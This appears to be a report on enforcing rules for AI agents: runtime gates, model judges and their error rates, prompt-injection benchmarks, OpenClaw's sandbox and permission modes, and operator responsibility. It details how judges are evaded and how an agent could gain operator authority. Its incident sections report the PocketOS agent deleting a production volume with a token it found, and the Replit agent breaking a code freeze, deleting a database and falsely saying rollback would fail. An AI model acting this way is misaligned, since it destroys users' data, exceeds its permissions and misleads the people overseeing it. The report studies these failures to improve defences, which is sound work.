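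A guarantee that an action will happen is not a safety property. If a customer has paid for a service, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering it, but the seller can still do nothing. Similarly, a gate could refuse all of an agent's other calls until it sends a refund confirmation, but could not make the agent send it.

A guarantee that something will happen becomes a safety property when it has a deadline, because missing the deadline is a breach at a definite time. But Schneider shows that a monitor cannot enforce a limit in seconds on how long a user waits for a resource, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program. It could enforce a limit counted in program steps. An operator who wants every complaint answered within two days therefore needs both a gate and something that acts, such as a scheduler that alerts a person.

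Rules about revealing information are even harder to enforce. An email gives away a secret if the email would have been different had the secret been different. A monitor sees only one run, but checking this depends on runs that never took place.

An operator can sometimes enforce a stricter rule instead. For example, if the agent is blocked from sending anything after it reads a secret file, its messages cannot reveal the file's contents. But the stricter rule also stops harmless runs, and in the extreme case it forbids everything. The FORGE gate applies a stricter rule of this kind by treating everything in the model's input as an influence on the next email, even if the model made no use of it. This is one likely reason agents behind FORGE completed fewer tasks in the prompt-injection tests.

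### An assistant that handles email and payments

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a preprint under review, extends this theory to agents. Schneider's monitor could check its conditions reliably. An agent's gate may depend on a model's judgement, and it must decide before an email or payment that nobody can take back. Ray's example is an assistant with three rules:

- It must not transfer more than a fixed total to any one recipient in a day.
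- It must send nothing after the user revokes its access.
- It must not email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.

Ray requires a gate to block every breach and never interfere with a run that follows the rule. He proves that a gate can do both only for safety properties, and only if its memory and the facts it can look up are enough to detect a breach. The rule about revoked access qualifies because the gate needs to store only whether the user has revoked access.

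The daily cap needs a running total for each recipient and day. If the assistant has already sent s to a recipient today and proposes to send v more, the gate allows the transfer only if

s + v ≤ c,

where c is the cap. It then adds v to the total. Suppose the cap is 500, and the bank also refuses any single transfer above 250. The assistant proposes three transfers of 200 to the same supplier.

| Transfer | Limit of 250 per transfer | Total including this transfer | Daily cap of 500 |
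|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 | Allows it | 200 | Allows it |
| Second 200 | Allows it | 400 | Allows it |
| Third 200 | Allows it | 600 | Refuses it |

The limit per transfer would allow any number of such payments. Only a gate that keeps a running total stops the third. Blocking that payment leaves the total at 400, so the assistant could still send the supplier another 100 that day.

The check is exact only if its inputs are right. Ray requires the date to come from a trusted clock, because a wrong date would start a new total. The recipient also needs to be identified correctly, because a supplier with two account numbers would have two totals unless somebody linked them.

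Ray's example of a rule that no gate can enforce is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If the gate allows the payment, the money has gone and the confirmation may never come. If the gate refuses, it may have blocked a payment that the assistant would have confirmed. Earlier theory allowed for monitors that hold an action back until the second action arrives. This works only if the first action can wait, but Ray's gate has to allow or refuse each payment when the assistant proposes it. The operator could instead require a confirmation before each payment, which is a different rule that a gate can enforce.

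Operators also need to know whether a rule they have written can ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can determine this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up. For caps, quotas and revocation, where totals only rise and the gate compares them with fixed numbers, a program can always determine it. This is a practical reason to keep the language for writing rules simple.

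### What the gate has to know

The policy function π(A, P, s, Σ) from Kaptein and colleagues gives the probability that a proposed action breaks a rule, and its inputs show what information different rules require. For the daily cap, the agent A is the payments assistant, its past actions P include the earlier transfers, and the proposed action s is the new transfer. The function returns 0 if the new total is within 500 and 1 otherwise.

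An ordinary permission is a much simpler function:

π = 0 if A may take actions of this type, and 1 otherwise.

It does not use the agent's past actions, the organisation's state or the details of the proposed action, so it cannot express the cap. Other rules need different inputs. A limit on the number of steps in a task needs only P. A rule that the agent must run a privacy check before it touches personal data needs P and s. A check that the agent has a registered owner and purpose needs only A, and the system can run it once, before the task starts.

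The organisation's shared state Σ is needed once a second agent pays the same suppliers. Suppose the two agents have together sent a supplier 400, and each now proposes another 100. If both checks read the old total before either payment updates it, both allow the transfer and the total reaches 600. Kaptein and colleagues describe software from Kyvvu, the company where two of them work, that updates its shared state with a delay, and they acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents run at once. A bank's database avoids the problem by making the second check wait for the first payment, which slows processing.

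When several rules apply to one action, Kaptein and colleagues combine the results into the probability that the action breaks at least one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

The organisation sets a risk budget, the expected number of violations it will tolerate, and chooses when to intervene so that the agents stay within it. If five rules each return a score of 0.1, the combined score is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, which could block an action that no single rule would have blocked. The formula treats the rules as independent, although all five may be reacting to the same feature of one email. Nobody has yet calibrated the scores against real violations, so 0.41 may not mean a 41% chance of a violation.

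Kaptein and colleagues require the function to return the same result for the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision from the log. A model that judges another model's actions may not meet this requirement, so they treat its verdict as another recorded step in P, and fixed rules then act on it.

### The personal-data rule and its judge

Only part of the assistant's third rule can be checked exactly. A gate can compare the recipient with the approved list, but no database field records whether the text of an email contains personal data. Ray's gate uses a judge, usually a language model, to score how likely an action is to break the rule, and blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. The judge can miss a breach or raise a false alarm.

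Suppose the assistant tries to send 10,000 emails to people who are not on the list, and 50 of them contain personal data. With a miss rate of 2%, the number of breaches that get through is

0.02 × 50 = 1.

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the number of legitimate emails the gate blocks is

0.05 × 9,950 = 497.5, or about 498.

The gate therefore blocks about 547 emails, of which only 49 contain personal data. A reviewer has to read about 11 blocked emails to find one breach. This happens even though both error rates are low, because legitimate emails outnumber breaches by 199 to one.

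Because the scores overlap, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Suppose a harmless email scores 60, perhaps because an order number looks like a phone number, and an email with a customer's address scores 40. A threshold of 30 blocks both, 70 lets both through, and 50 blocks the harmless email but lets the address through, so no threshold handles both correctly.

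The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, generalizes this. For any miss rate the operator will tolerate, there is a lowest false-alarm rate that any rule using the same information can achieve. Ray points out that this limit also applies to wrappers and combinations of rules. A judge that separated the two kinds of email perfectly would have no trade-off, but then its verdict would be as good as an exact check.

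Better information can reduce both errors, but only if the judge can understand it. Ray built 123 pairs of cases in which the proposed action and all the text were identical. In one case the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from the output of a tool, which had no authority to give instructions. A judge that saw only the action could do no better than 50% at telling them apart. When judges also saw the instruction's source, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised case the higher score in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. The figure was 56.1% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 50% for one with half a billion.

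Ray also tested whether an operator can choose a threshold that guarantees a maximum miss rate. The method takes n known breaches, ranks their scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at position

(n + 1) × target miss rate, rounded down.

With 17 known breaches and a target of 5%, the cutoff score's position is (17 + 1) × 0.05 = 0.9, which rounds down to zero. There is no score at position zero, so the gate has to block everything. The operator needs at least 19 known breaches for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target.

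This happened in Ray's test of 23 judges. The judges scored 132 short instructions from the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo, of which 35 were attackers' goals. Ray used half of the instructions to set the threshold and the other half to test it. That left too few attackers' goals to set a threshold for a 5% target, so every judge had to block everything. At a 10% target, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the legitimate instructions. The judges saw none of the context that surrounds a real tool call, so they might do better in real use.

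The guarantee also depends on future breaches resembling the known ones, and attackers have a strong incentive to make theirs different. When Ray altered the text shown to 11 judges without changing the underlying request, the miss rates of eight of them rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

### How a refusal changes the agent's next step

A convenient way to test a judge is to let an agent run without a gate, have the judge score the agent's tool calls, and count the judge's errors. Ray shows this can mislead, because a real gate changes the rest of the run. He describes two systems that behave identically when nothing blocks them. After a block, one stops safely and the other may propose a new breach. So no analysis of ungated runs can show which system the operator has. A gate that stops every breach will also block more legitimate actions in the second system, because there are more proposals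 to judge.

To test the effect of a gate, Ray ran a small agent, Qwen2.5 7B, through 949 AgentDojo episodes containing prompt injections. He repeated the episodes with a 7-billion-parameter judge and with a 3-billion-parameter judge that had a lower threshold.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7-billion judge | 12% | 30 of 949 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
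| 3-billion judge | 78% | 4 of 949 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The 3-billion-parameter judge prevented most attacks, but it did so by blocking nearly four calls in five. In the 560 office-work episodes, no attack succeeded even without a gate, so the gate brought no measurable benefit there, and task completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The 7-billion-parameter judge interfered little with the agent's work, but its effect on attacks across all the tasks could be due to chance. The two judges used different thresholds, so the comparison does not show that the smaller model is the better judge.

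Ray tried Gemma-2-9B, the reference judge in the test on short instructions, at three thresholds on banking and workplace-chat tasks. None of the thresholds significantly reduced successful attacks. At one threshold, the judge blocked 35% of the calls in the banking tasks, yet successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 in 144 episodes.

Ray then reran 389 episodes and compared each with its gated version. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changed what the agent did next. The evidence is weaker than that, because some of those attacks may come from variation between runs. Without any gate, the same 389 episodes produced 45 successful attacks the first time and 38 the second.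 The mathematical argument doesn't depend on the attacks that succeeded only with a gate.

A gate can account for how an agent reacts to being blocked if it keeps a record of its own refusals. Ray calculated the best possible gates for an invented agent that tries again after a block, with the chance of a breach held to 5% per episode. The agent's second attempt always got the same score, but it was much more likely to be a breach if the first had looked suspicious. A gate that used the earlier score and its own earlier decision blocked an average of 0.55 legitimate actions per episode. One that used only the current score and the step number blocked 0.86, and one with a fixed threshold blocked 1.14. An operator would have to measure how its own agent reacts to refusals before designing such a gate.

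### Strict and fuzzy rules

Baracaldo arranges rules and mechanisms in a grid. A rule can be strict, with a precise definition, or fuzzy. Enforcement can be hard, meaning deterministic and often with a guarantee, or soft, meaning that it relies on a model and may fail. Both are matters of degree. These are her examples:

| | Hard enforcement | Soft enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | A list of forbidden words; a pattern match that removes Social Security numbers and names; access control on a database | An instruction to the model not to delete the database |
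| Fuzzy rule | None available for sycophancy | A trained classifier that detects hateful speech; adjusting a model's internal activations to reduce sycophancy |

Baracaldo approves of hard enforcement for strict rules and soft enforcement for fuzzy ones. Using an instruction when a hard mechanism is available is a poor choice, which she calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. Some systems split a complex instruction into small pieces, check the model's work on each, and have the work redone if necessary. She places these between hard and soft enforcement.

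The grid is useful because it separates the wording of a rule from the strength of its enforcement. But one of the examples is less strict than it looks. A pattern can find a Social Security number because it has a fixed format, but names have no fixed format, and a word like "Rose" may refer to a customer or a flower. A pattern match therefore enforces "remove all names" only approximately, even though it enforces "remove anything that matches this pattern" perfectly. Baracaldo suggests adding approximate matching for private data, which can find more of it but brings back the trade-off between misses and false alarms.

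A word list is also a strict substitute for a fuzzy rule about hateful speech. It misses hateful sentences made of ordinary words and may block a quotation in a history lesson. Baracaldo therefore recommends using a list and a classifier together in some cases. The retailer could apply its personal-data rule in a similar way, using a fixed check to block anything that looks like a payment-card number and leaving the rest of the email to the judge.

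The number of rules strict enough for hard enforcement depends on the agent's job. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined the written requirements in three benchmarks for agents with a limited job, including the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench. It found that deterministic checks could enforce 74% of the requirements, and that 95% of these needed only simple checks, mostly on the inputs to a tool. When the rules were only in the prompt, agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Adding the checks removed a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before.

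The 74% comes from benchmarks that already had precise rules. Of the 80 agent benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 61% stated no security or safety requirements, and another 24% gave only goals such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. All the benchmarks with checkable rules covered agents with a limited job. A general assistant with a browser and a shell probably has a larger share of rules that nobody can state exactly.

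### Is a probabilistic check a control?

Hong and colleagues argue that a probabilistic check is not enough for some companies. If one leaked patient database would cause severe damage, the company needs to know whether the leak can happen at all, not just that the average rate is low. In their tests, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of τ²-bench runs with a violation from 52% to 20%, but they doubt that further progress of this kind would give such a company enough confidence to deploy an agent. On this view, a check that sometimes misses violations is useful, but an operator cannot rely on it to rule them out.

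The case for calling the judge a control starts with the lack of an exact check for personal data in free text. Without the judge, all 50 breaches in the earlier example would go out instead of one. Auditors accept controls that sometimes fail, as long as the controls give reasonable assurance of meeting the objective. The Frontier Model Forum counts classifiers as controls, and Kaptein and colleagues' risk budget assumes that some violations will happen. A strict definition would leave the operator with no control over many fuzzy rules.

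A probabilistic check is a control in the broad sense, but whether it is an enforcing control depends on how the operator states the rule. The gate fully enforces "send no email that the judge scores at 50 or above", because it blocks every such email whatever the agent does. It does not fully enforce "send no personal data to unapproved recipients", because the judge may give an email that breaks this rule a score of 40, and the gate would let it through. For the second rule, the operator should claim only that the check reduces breaches, and say by how much.

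The check is still more than an instruction, because a breach now requires both the agent and the judge to make a mistake. If the agent puts personal data in one of every 200 emails and the judge misses 2% of those, one email in 10,000 leaks data. This assumes the judge is no worse at spotting this agent's breaches than other breaches. If both models fail to recognise a delivery note as personal data, the judge will miss that kind of breach nearly every time. Baracaldo advises against using a model to guard itself because whatever misleads the agent may also mislead its judge.

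The damage from a single miss also matters. A retailer may accept one leaked address in 10,000 emails, but not one email with the whole customer list attached. The judge could miss either. A daily cap on how many customer records the agent can read would limit the loss, and a gate can enforce that cap exactly.

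## Controls that the operator can switch off

A gate can stop the retailer's agent from reading more than a set number of customer records a day, but whoever set that number can raise it or remove the gate. The same is true of most measures around an agent. The retailer may not mind, because it wanted to restrict the agent, not itself. Whether a removable measure is enough therefore depends on who it has to restrict.

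### The agent, outsiders and the operator

A measure may restrict the agent, outsiders who try to steer it, or the operator. OpenClaw's sandbox restricts the agent. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, while a sandbox is running, the software rejects any request to run a tool on the host. The operator can turn the sandbox off, but the agent cannot leave it by naming another destination.

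The pairing code that OpenClaw sends to unknown people restricts outsiders by keeping them from giving the agent orders. It doesn't protect against text from a stranger in an email or web page that the agent reads.

Measures that bind the operator are rarer. Claude Duet, an Anthropic agent that works through a cloud browser while its user is away, has one. Duet may not trade securities or move money between bank accounts even if the user approves, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026).

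An operator may be able to get around a rule even if no setting turns it off. OpenClaw blocks access to certain system folders and credential files from inside a sandbox, even when the operator overrides its other folder limits. But this block has no effect if the operator runs the agent without a sandbox. The operator could also remove the block from the code, since OpenClaw is open source. A limit can bind the operator of such software only if it is on a system that somebody else runs.

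### Keeping the operator's authority away from the agent

A sandbox that the operator can switch off is still an enforcing control over the agent if the agent can neither switch it off itself nor get the operator's authority to do so. The second condition is harder to be sure of, because an agent can get that authority in several ways.

One way an agent can become an operator is through file access. OpenClaw tells operators to treat anyone who can modify the Gateway's configuration as a trusted operator. By that standard, an agent that can write to the configuration file is an operator too. OpenClaw warns that a workspace as broad as the home directory can expose this file to the agent's file tools. If the sandbox is on with its default settings, the agent works in a separate folder instead.

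The agent can also ask for a lasting change to the configuration. Full Access, OpenClaw's least restrictive mode, normally lets permitted changes through automatically. OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* explains that OpenClaw also infers this mode when the agent can already run any command on the Gateway's host and no other policy restricts it. A sandboxed agent does not meet that condition, so a person has to approve the exact change with an approval card or a specific command. Replying "yes" in the chat is not enough. OpenClaw does not let a model approve an increase in its own permissions.

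The operator can switch off much of this protection. An operator who explicitly selects Full Access, or gives standing approval for the agent's changes, gives the agent administrative power that does not depend on its own tools. According to OpenClaw, the agent may then install plugins or configure services that run code on the host, even if the operator has denied it shell access. The operator can set OpenClaw to require a person's approval for such changes even in Full Access.

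Software faults can also undo the separation. In OpenClaw releases before 2026.4.20, a manipulated agent could change protected operator settings, including the sandbox policy, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026).

### OpenClaw's trusted operator

OpenClaw's maintainers assume that the people in charge of a Gateway trust one another. In May 2026, they described OpenClaw as a personal assistant with one trusted operator, though they accepted that a company team could share an agent used strictly for business. By September, the supported scope was "a single operator or a mutually trusting team". People who do not trust each other need separate Gateways, preferably under separate operating system accounts or on separate machines.

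OpenClaw runs commands on the host without approval by default, on the assumption that the only person giving orders owns the computer and could type the same commands by hand. Under that assumption, approval prompts would help the owner catch accidents but would not protect one user from another. OpenClaw calls the prompts "guardrails for operator intent" and their absence by default "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself".

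The default has been in place since at least April 2026, when OpenClaw listed it as a change in release 2026.4.2 under the name "YOLO mode". The sentence about intentional UX was in the documentation in both May and September. *The trust boundary* describes the same default and adds that an "enterprise posture requires explicit configuration". OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* gave operators more alternatives by introducing permission modes for individual sessions, but existing sessions without a mode kept their earlier behaviour.

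The maintainers' advice is more cautious than their default. In May they told operators to "start with the smallest access that still works" and widen it later. For coding agents, OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends a mode in which a second model reviews most commands that are not on an approved list.

An agent that handles email reads text from strangers, so the description of prompt injection as "not a vulnerability by itself" fits better when an agent reads only what its owner writes. According to OpenClaw, the maintainers usually close a report of prompt injection without action unless the attack also bypasses a policy, a login or a sandbox. Because the sandbox and the approval prompts are both off by default, an injection that led to a harmful command might not bypass any control, and so would not count as a vulnerability.

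This is consistent with OpenClaw's broader advice to decide who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to assume that someone can manipulate the model. But it leaves the operator to limit the damage, and the default settings do little to help.

### Reasons to leave the choice to operators

Operators know what the agent has to do. The retailer may need it to delete thousands of test orders tonight and nothing next month, and no single limit chosen by a software developer would suit both. Strict limits can also prevent much useful work, as they did in the FORGE experiments. The Frontier Model Forum warns that restricting an agent's scope can make it less useful, and notes that some users have more skill and more tolerance for risk than others.

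Operators usually own the systems as well. A person may delete any file on their home computer, so software that refused to let an agent do the same at their request would restrict how they use their own property. The owner could often get around the restriction by changing the code or installing other software.

Operators also bear much of the loss. TechRadar's opinion piece *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* points out that when an assistant transfers funds or deletes data, the business must deal with the financial, legal and operational consequences. The article presents this as a warning, but it is also a reason to trust the operator's judgement, since someone who bears the consequences of a mistake has an incentive to choose carefully.

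### Reasons not to

Many operators may never choose whether to use a sandbox. If people choose OpenClaw mainly for its ease of use, as IMDA believes, few will start by configuring one, and most installations will run with the maintainers' default. This is an inference from why people install OpenClaw, not from data on how they run it.

Operators who do choose may choose badly, as the 113 people without a software background did when they wrote permission policies. The argument that operators know the task best is weak for users like these.

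Other people also bear losses. If the agent leaks the retailer's customer list, the retailer may lose business, but the customers, who had no say in the settings, lose their privacy. Colleagues can be affected too, because an OpenClaw agent running outside a sandbox can by default read every session on the same Gateway, including other users' transcripts. According to OpenClaw, an agent with messaging tools can also send messages across conversations and chat services unless the operator restricts it.

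Convenience can also lead to looser settings over time. The April release, which made running commands without approval the default, is the clearest example. Another may be the change to the file on the host that sets a minimum level of approval. In July 2026, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* stated that this file prevailed whenever it was stricter than the main configuration. By November, an administrator could override it by explicitly giving a session full access.

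But OpenClaw's maintainers have also tightened settings. The August release that introduced the session modes reserved full access for administrators and let operators revoke standing approvals for recurring jobs. OpenClaw's history shows that an update can remove an existing limit, but one product is not enough evidence that settings generally become looser.

These objections matter more for some operators than for others. Someone who runs an agent on a spare laptop, with no access to private accounts, risks little that belongs to anyone else. The retailer holds its customers' addresses, so it has a weaker claim to complete discretion, and a single engineer in a hurry has an even weaker one.

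### Between free choice and fixed rules

The mildest alternative is a safe default, which starts the agent with little access and lets the operator add more. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox, works this way. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes a policy that takes effect when the sandbox is created and lists the network services the agent may contact. If the agent tries to reach any other address, the software intercepts the request, and the operator decides whether to approve the address.

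A default like this protects operators who never open the settings, but an operator who finds it annoying can switch it off. It can also allow too much for a particular job. NemoClaw's initial list includes GitHub and Telegram, and an agent could send data out through either. The retailer would probably want to remove both before giving the agent customer records.

An organisation can go further with settings that its individual users cannot loosen. OpenClaw's session modes show how this works.

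| Mode | Files the agent can reach | Who reviews commands that need approval | Who may select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Can read the session's folder | Nobody; OpenClaw refuses all commands | Users with write permission |
| Ask me | Can read and change the session's folder | A person | Users with write permission |
| Auto-review | Can read and change the session's folder | Another model, which can pass the decision to a person | Users with write permission |
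| Full access | All files, unless a sandbox or other limit applies | Nobody | Administrators only |

If an administrator makes full access the default for new sessions, a user without administrative rights gets Auto-review instead. Command settings for a single message can make an explicit mode stricter but not looser. An administrator can also deny a tool altogether, and OpenClaw's *Policy as code* states that a denial overrides even the setting that lets commands run outside the sandbox.

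These limits work only if ordinary users have no other way to change the configuration. OpenClaw describes its roles as guardrails for collaboration, not isolation between people who distrust each other. An engineer who can edit the Gateway's files can bypass the modes, so the retailer should run the Gateway on a machine that its engineers do not administer.

If a second machine runs sessions for the Gateway, its owner can also set limits on it. The machine's configuration can put each session in a separate container, and OpenClaw has no way for the Gateway to request otherwise.

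A limit built into an outside service binds everyone who uses the service, including the operator. The retailer's backup provider, for instance, could keep deleted copies for 30 days and give customers no way to shorten the period. During that time, the copies would survive deletion by a mistaken agent, a careless administrator or a thief with the administrator's password. But the provider would have to apply the rule to every customer, including those with a good reason to erase data at once.

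Outside services might be better able to limit an agent if they could tell it from its owner. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that merchants and websites may be able to detect how much authority an agent has. It also notes that existing login standards assume a single identity, either a person or a machine with predictable behaviour. If an agent logs in with its owner's ordinary credential, the service cannot easily give it fewer rights than the owner.

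Developers can also fix limits themselves, as Anthropic does in Duet. Duet may not trade, make bank transfers, or access someone else's account. It needs the user's approval each time it makes a payment or creates an account, and the same rules apply to background routines. An automated check, separate from the model doing the task, assesses whether each action matches what the user intended.

Anthropic is well placed to enforce such rules because it runs both the browser and the service that adds sign-in tokens to requests. A developer that only supplies the model for somebody else's harness can train the model to refuse or can screen its output, but it does not control the operator's tools or credentials.

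An absolute rule can also be enforced imperfectly. Anthropic instructs Duet never to share full payment-card numbers, even when the user asks, and a classifier screens outgoing messages for sensitive information. Anthropic acknowledges that the checks may miss some of it.

Fixed limits also restrict users who have legitimate reasons to exceed them. For example, a Duet user cannot delegate a monthly transfer between two of their own accounts. Anthropic can change the limits even though users cannot, and it plans to keep adjusting how often Duet asks for approval.

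### Dividing the responsibility

The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief describes agent security as a shared responsibility. The Forum expects developers to anticipate how others will deploy their models, assess the general risks and keep improving defences against prompt injection. Deployers, who offer the agent to users, can apply established measures such as sandboxes, least privilege, monitoring and, where appropriate, audit logs. Users decide what to use the agent for and which permissions to grant, and the Forum notes that broader permissions increase the possible damage.

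The brief recommends that guidance for each party cover the layers that party controls. It lists the providers of tools and harnesses as a separate group, but it only describes what they supply and gives them no specific duties. This omission is significant because a harness's maintainers decide whether a new installation starts with a sandbox. And someone who installs OpenClaw at home is both the deployer and the user, has the duties of both, and may have no training in security.

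Citing May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency, the Forum says that the permission controls in MCP, which connects agents to tools, depend on disciplined implementation and not on the protocol alone. In practice, this leaves much of the responsibility with whoever builds and configures each connection.

Providers can also divide security work between themselves. NVIDIA's *OpenClaw Security Controls Beyond NemoClaw's Scope* states that NemoClaw handles the sandbox, network, files and credentials, and leaves application security to OpenClaw, which includes deciding who can message the agent, which tools it may use and how to treat untrusted text.

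An explicit division like this is useful, but it can go out of date. NVIDIA lists among OpenClaw's protections a scanner that by default blocks the installation of add-ons with critical findings. However, OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* states that OpenClaw has no built-in local blocking of dangerous code during installation, and that operators can supply their own policy. NVIDIA tells readers to check OpenClaw's current documentation, and an operator who didn't could be relying on a check that neither product performs.

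## Whether better configuration would have prevented known failures

PocketOS, Cursor and Railway each had a chance to limit the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's production database in April 2026. PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, chose the agent's instructions and tools. Cursor supplied the harness, which ran Claude Opus 4.6. Railway hosted the database and decided what an access token could do. PocketOS and Railway both published accounts, which can help identify which setting, if any, would have prevented the loss.

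### PocketOS, April 2026

Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's. The two accounts agree on most of the sequence of events.

The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided, without asking anyone, to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage Railway attaches to a service. It looked for a credential that would let it delete the volume and found a token in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.

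The agent then sent one request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway commands. The request contained the token, the operation "volumeDelete" and the volume's identifier. Railway accepted the token and at once deleted the volume, which held the production data, without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were lost with it, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived at rental firms to collect cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored the old copy and helped the firms rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

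The agent had written rules. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it quoted a rule against destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asks for them. Crane says the rules it cited are consistent with Cursor's documented prompt and his own project's rules. But git tracks versions of code, and a request to delete a Railway volume is not a git command, so the agent violated the rule's purpose but arguably not its wording.

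The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weaker evidence than a confession because a model writes its explanation afterward, in answer to a question, and that explanation may not describe what led to the action.

### What the token could do

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been narrower. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that nothing warned him when he created this one. Abdelwahab replies that narrower scopes existed and that this token had the broadest scope, which covers everything in the customer's account.

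Railway is right about environments, since an earlier version of its *Public API Reference* already described project tokens that work in only one environment. Crane seems to be right about operations, since Railway's *Public API* sorts tokens by what they can reach (a whole account, one workspace or one environment), not by what they can do there. OAuth, a fourth method, allows finer permissions, but Railway intends it for outside applications acting for a user.

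A narrower token might therefore not have saved the database. If the domains belonged to production services, as seems likely, PocketOS would have needed a production token, which could probably have deleted the production volume as well. A staging token would have been safe but useless for the domains. Abdelwahab writes that "the right scope existed", which may be true of the environment but not of the task. He concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

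### What is established about the access and the recovery

Press accounts differ on how the agent got its access. Jacobs writes in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the agent "was allowed to operate with production-level access". Crane and Abdelwahab both say it found the token on the user's machine. Nobody gave it the token for this job, but nothing prevented it from reading the file that contained the token or from contacting Railway.

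Accounts of the loss also conflict. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, records a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". The 30 hours probably come from Crane's post, which he wrote while still waiting to hear whether Railway could recover anything. By then his customers were working again, with gaps in their data.

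Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway had recovered the database and that the customer had "all their data". Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery, but the claim that nothing is missing comes from Railway. PocketOS had been without about three months of records for more than a day.

Railway could do this because it keeps its own copies at another site in case of events such as a data-centre failure. Crane did not know whether these copies could help him, and Railway could not tell him for over 30 hours. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in Railway's interface.

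### Railway's reversible delete

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) announced that a volume deleted through the API would remain recoverable for 48 hours. Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups.

Railway's *Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025) had introduced the same 48-hour grace period eight months before the incident. When sungkhum asked on Railway's forum what would change, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, the reply was that deletions from the dashboard, the web page customers use, had long had a grace period, but deletions through the API, which programs use, had not. Leaving the API without this safeguard plainly breached Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation.

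The new window may not cover a volume that a customer wipes, which empties it without deleting it. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* that they had accidentally replaced a database volume. The reply offered the 48-hour restoration if the volume had been deleted, but indicated that this would not help if the customer had wiped it. Railway's *Backups* still lists the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups."

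Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* says that volume backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against deletion of the volume, and advises customers to regularly export a copy to storage outside the project. A customer who follows this advice does not depend on Railway's own disaster copies.

Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which offers agents a fixed set of tools and leaves no token on the disk. He overstates its protection when he writes that with these tools "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". The PocketOS agent used none of the interfaces Railway had designed for agents, but called the API directly with a credential it had found. A safer set of tools would not stop an agent from using a token that is still in a file.

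### Replit, July 2025

The instruction at PocketOS was arguably badly worded, but the one in the Replit case was not. Replit is a service where people build and run applications by describing what they want to an agent. SaaStr, a business community for software companies, had spent more than 100 hours building an application this way when the agent deleted the application's production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

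SaaStr had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and had repeatedly warned the agent about it, including eleven times in capital letters. According to SaaStr, the agent made changes anyway after its database queries came back empty. In a session that long, the warnings may have dropped out of the model's input, as the rule did in the compaction experiments, but no account confirms or rules this out.

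The warnings mattered so much because nothing else would have stopped the agent. At the time, Replit applications used one database for both development and live data. SaaStr had not realised this, and says that Replit's design made it impossible to enforce a freeze. The agent had the permissions it needed for ordinary development work, and these also covered the live records.

Afterwards, the agent told SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, described a rollback that also reverses database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently.

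Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". Within days, the company announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. That doubt is reasonable, because a user who wants the agent to resume some work has to leave that mode.

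The separation is a stronger measure. Replit states in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data from a copy that accepts no changes. The agent can still affect the production database indirectly, because when a user publishes an application, Replit copies the agent's structural changes from the development database to the production database, including the removal of columns and tables. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so protecting the live data depends on the user reading the warning. If someone removes the whole production database by mistake, Replit can restore it within seven days.

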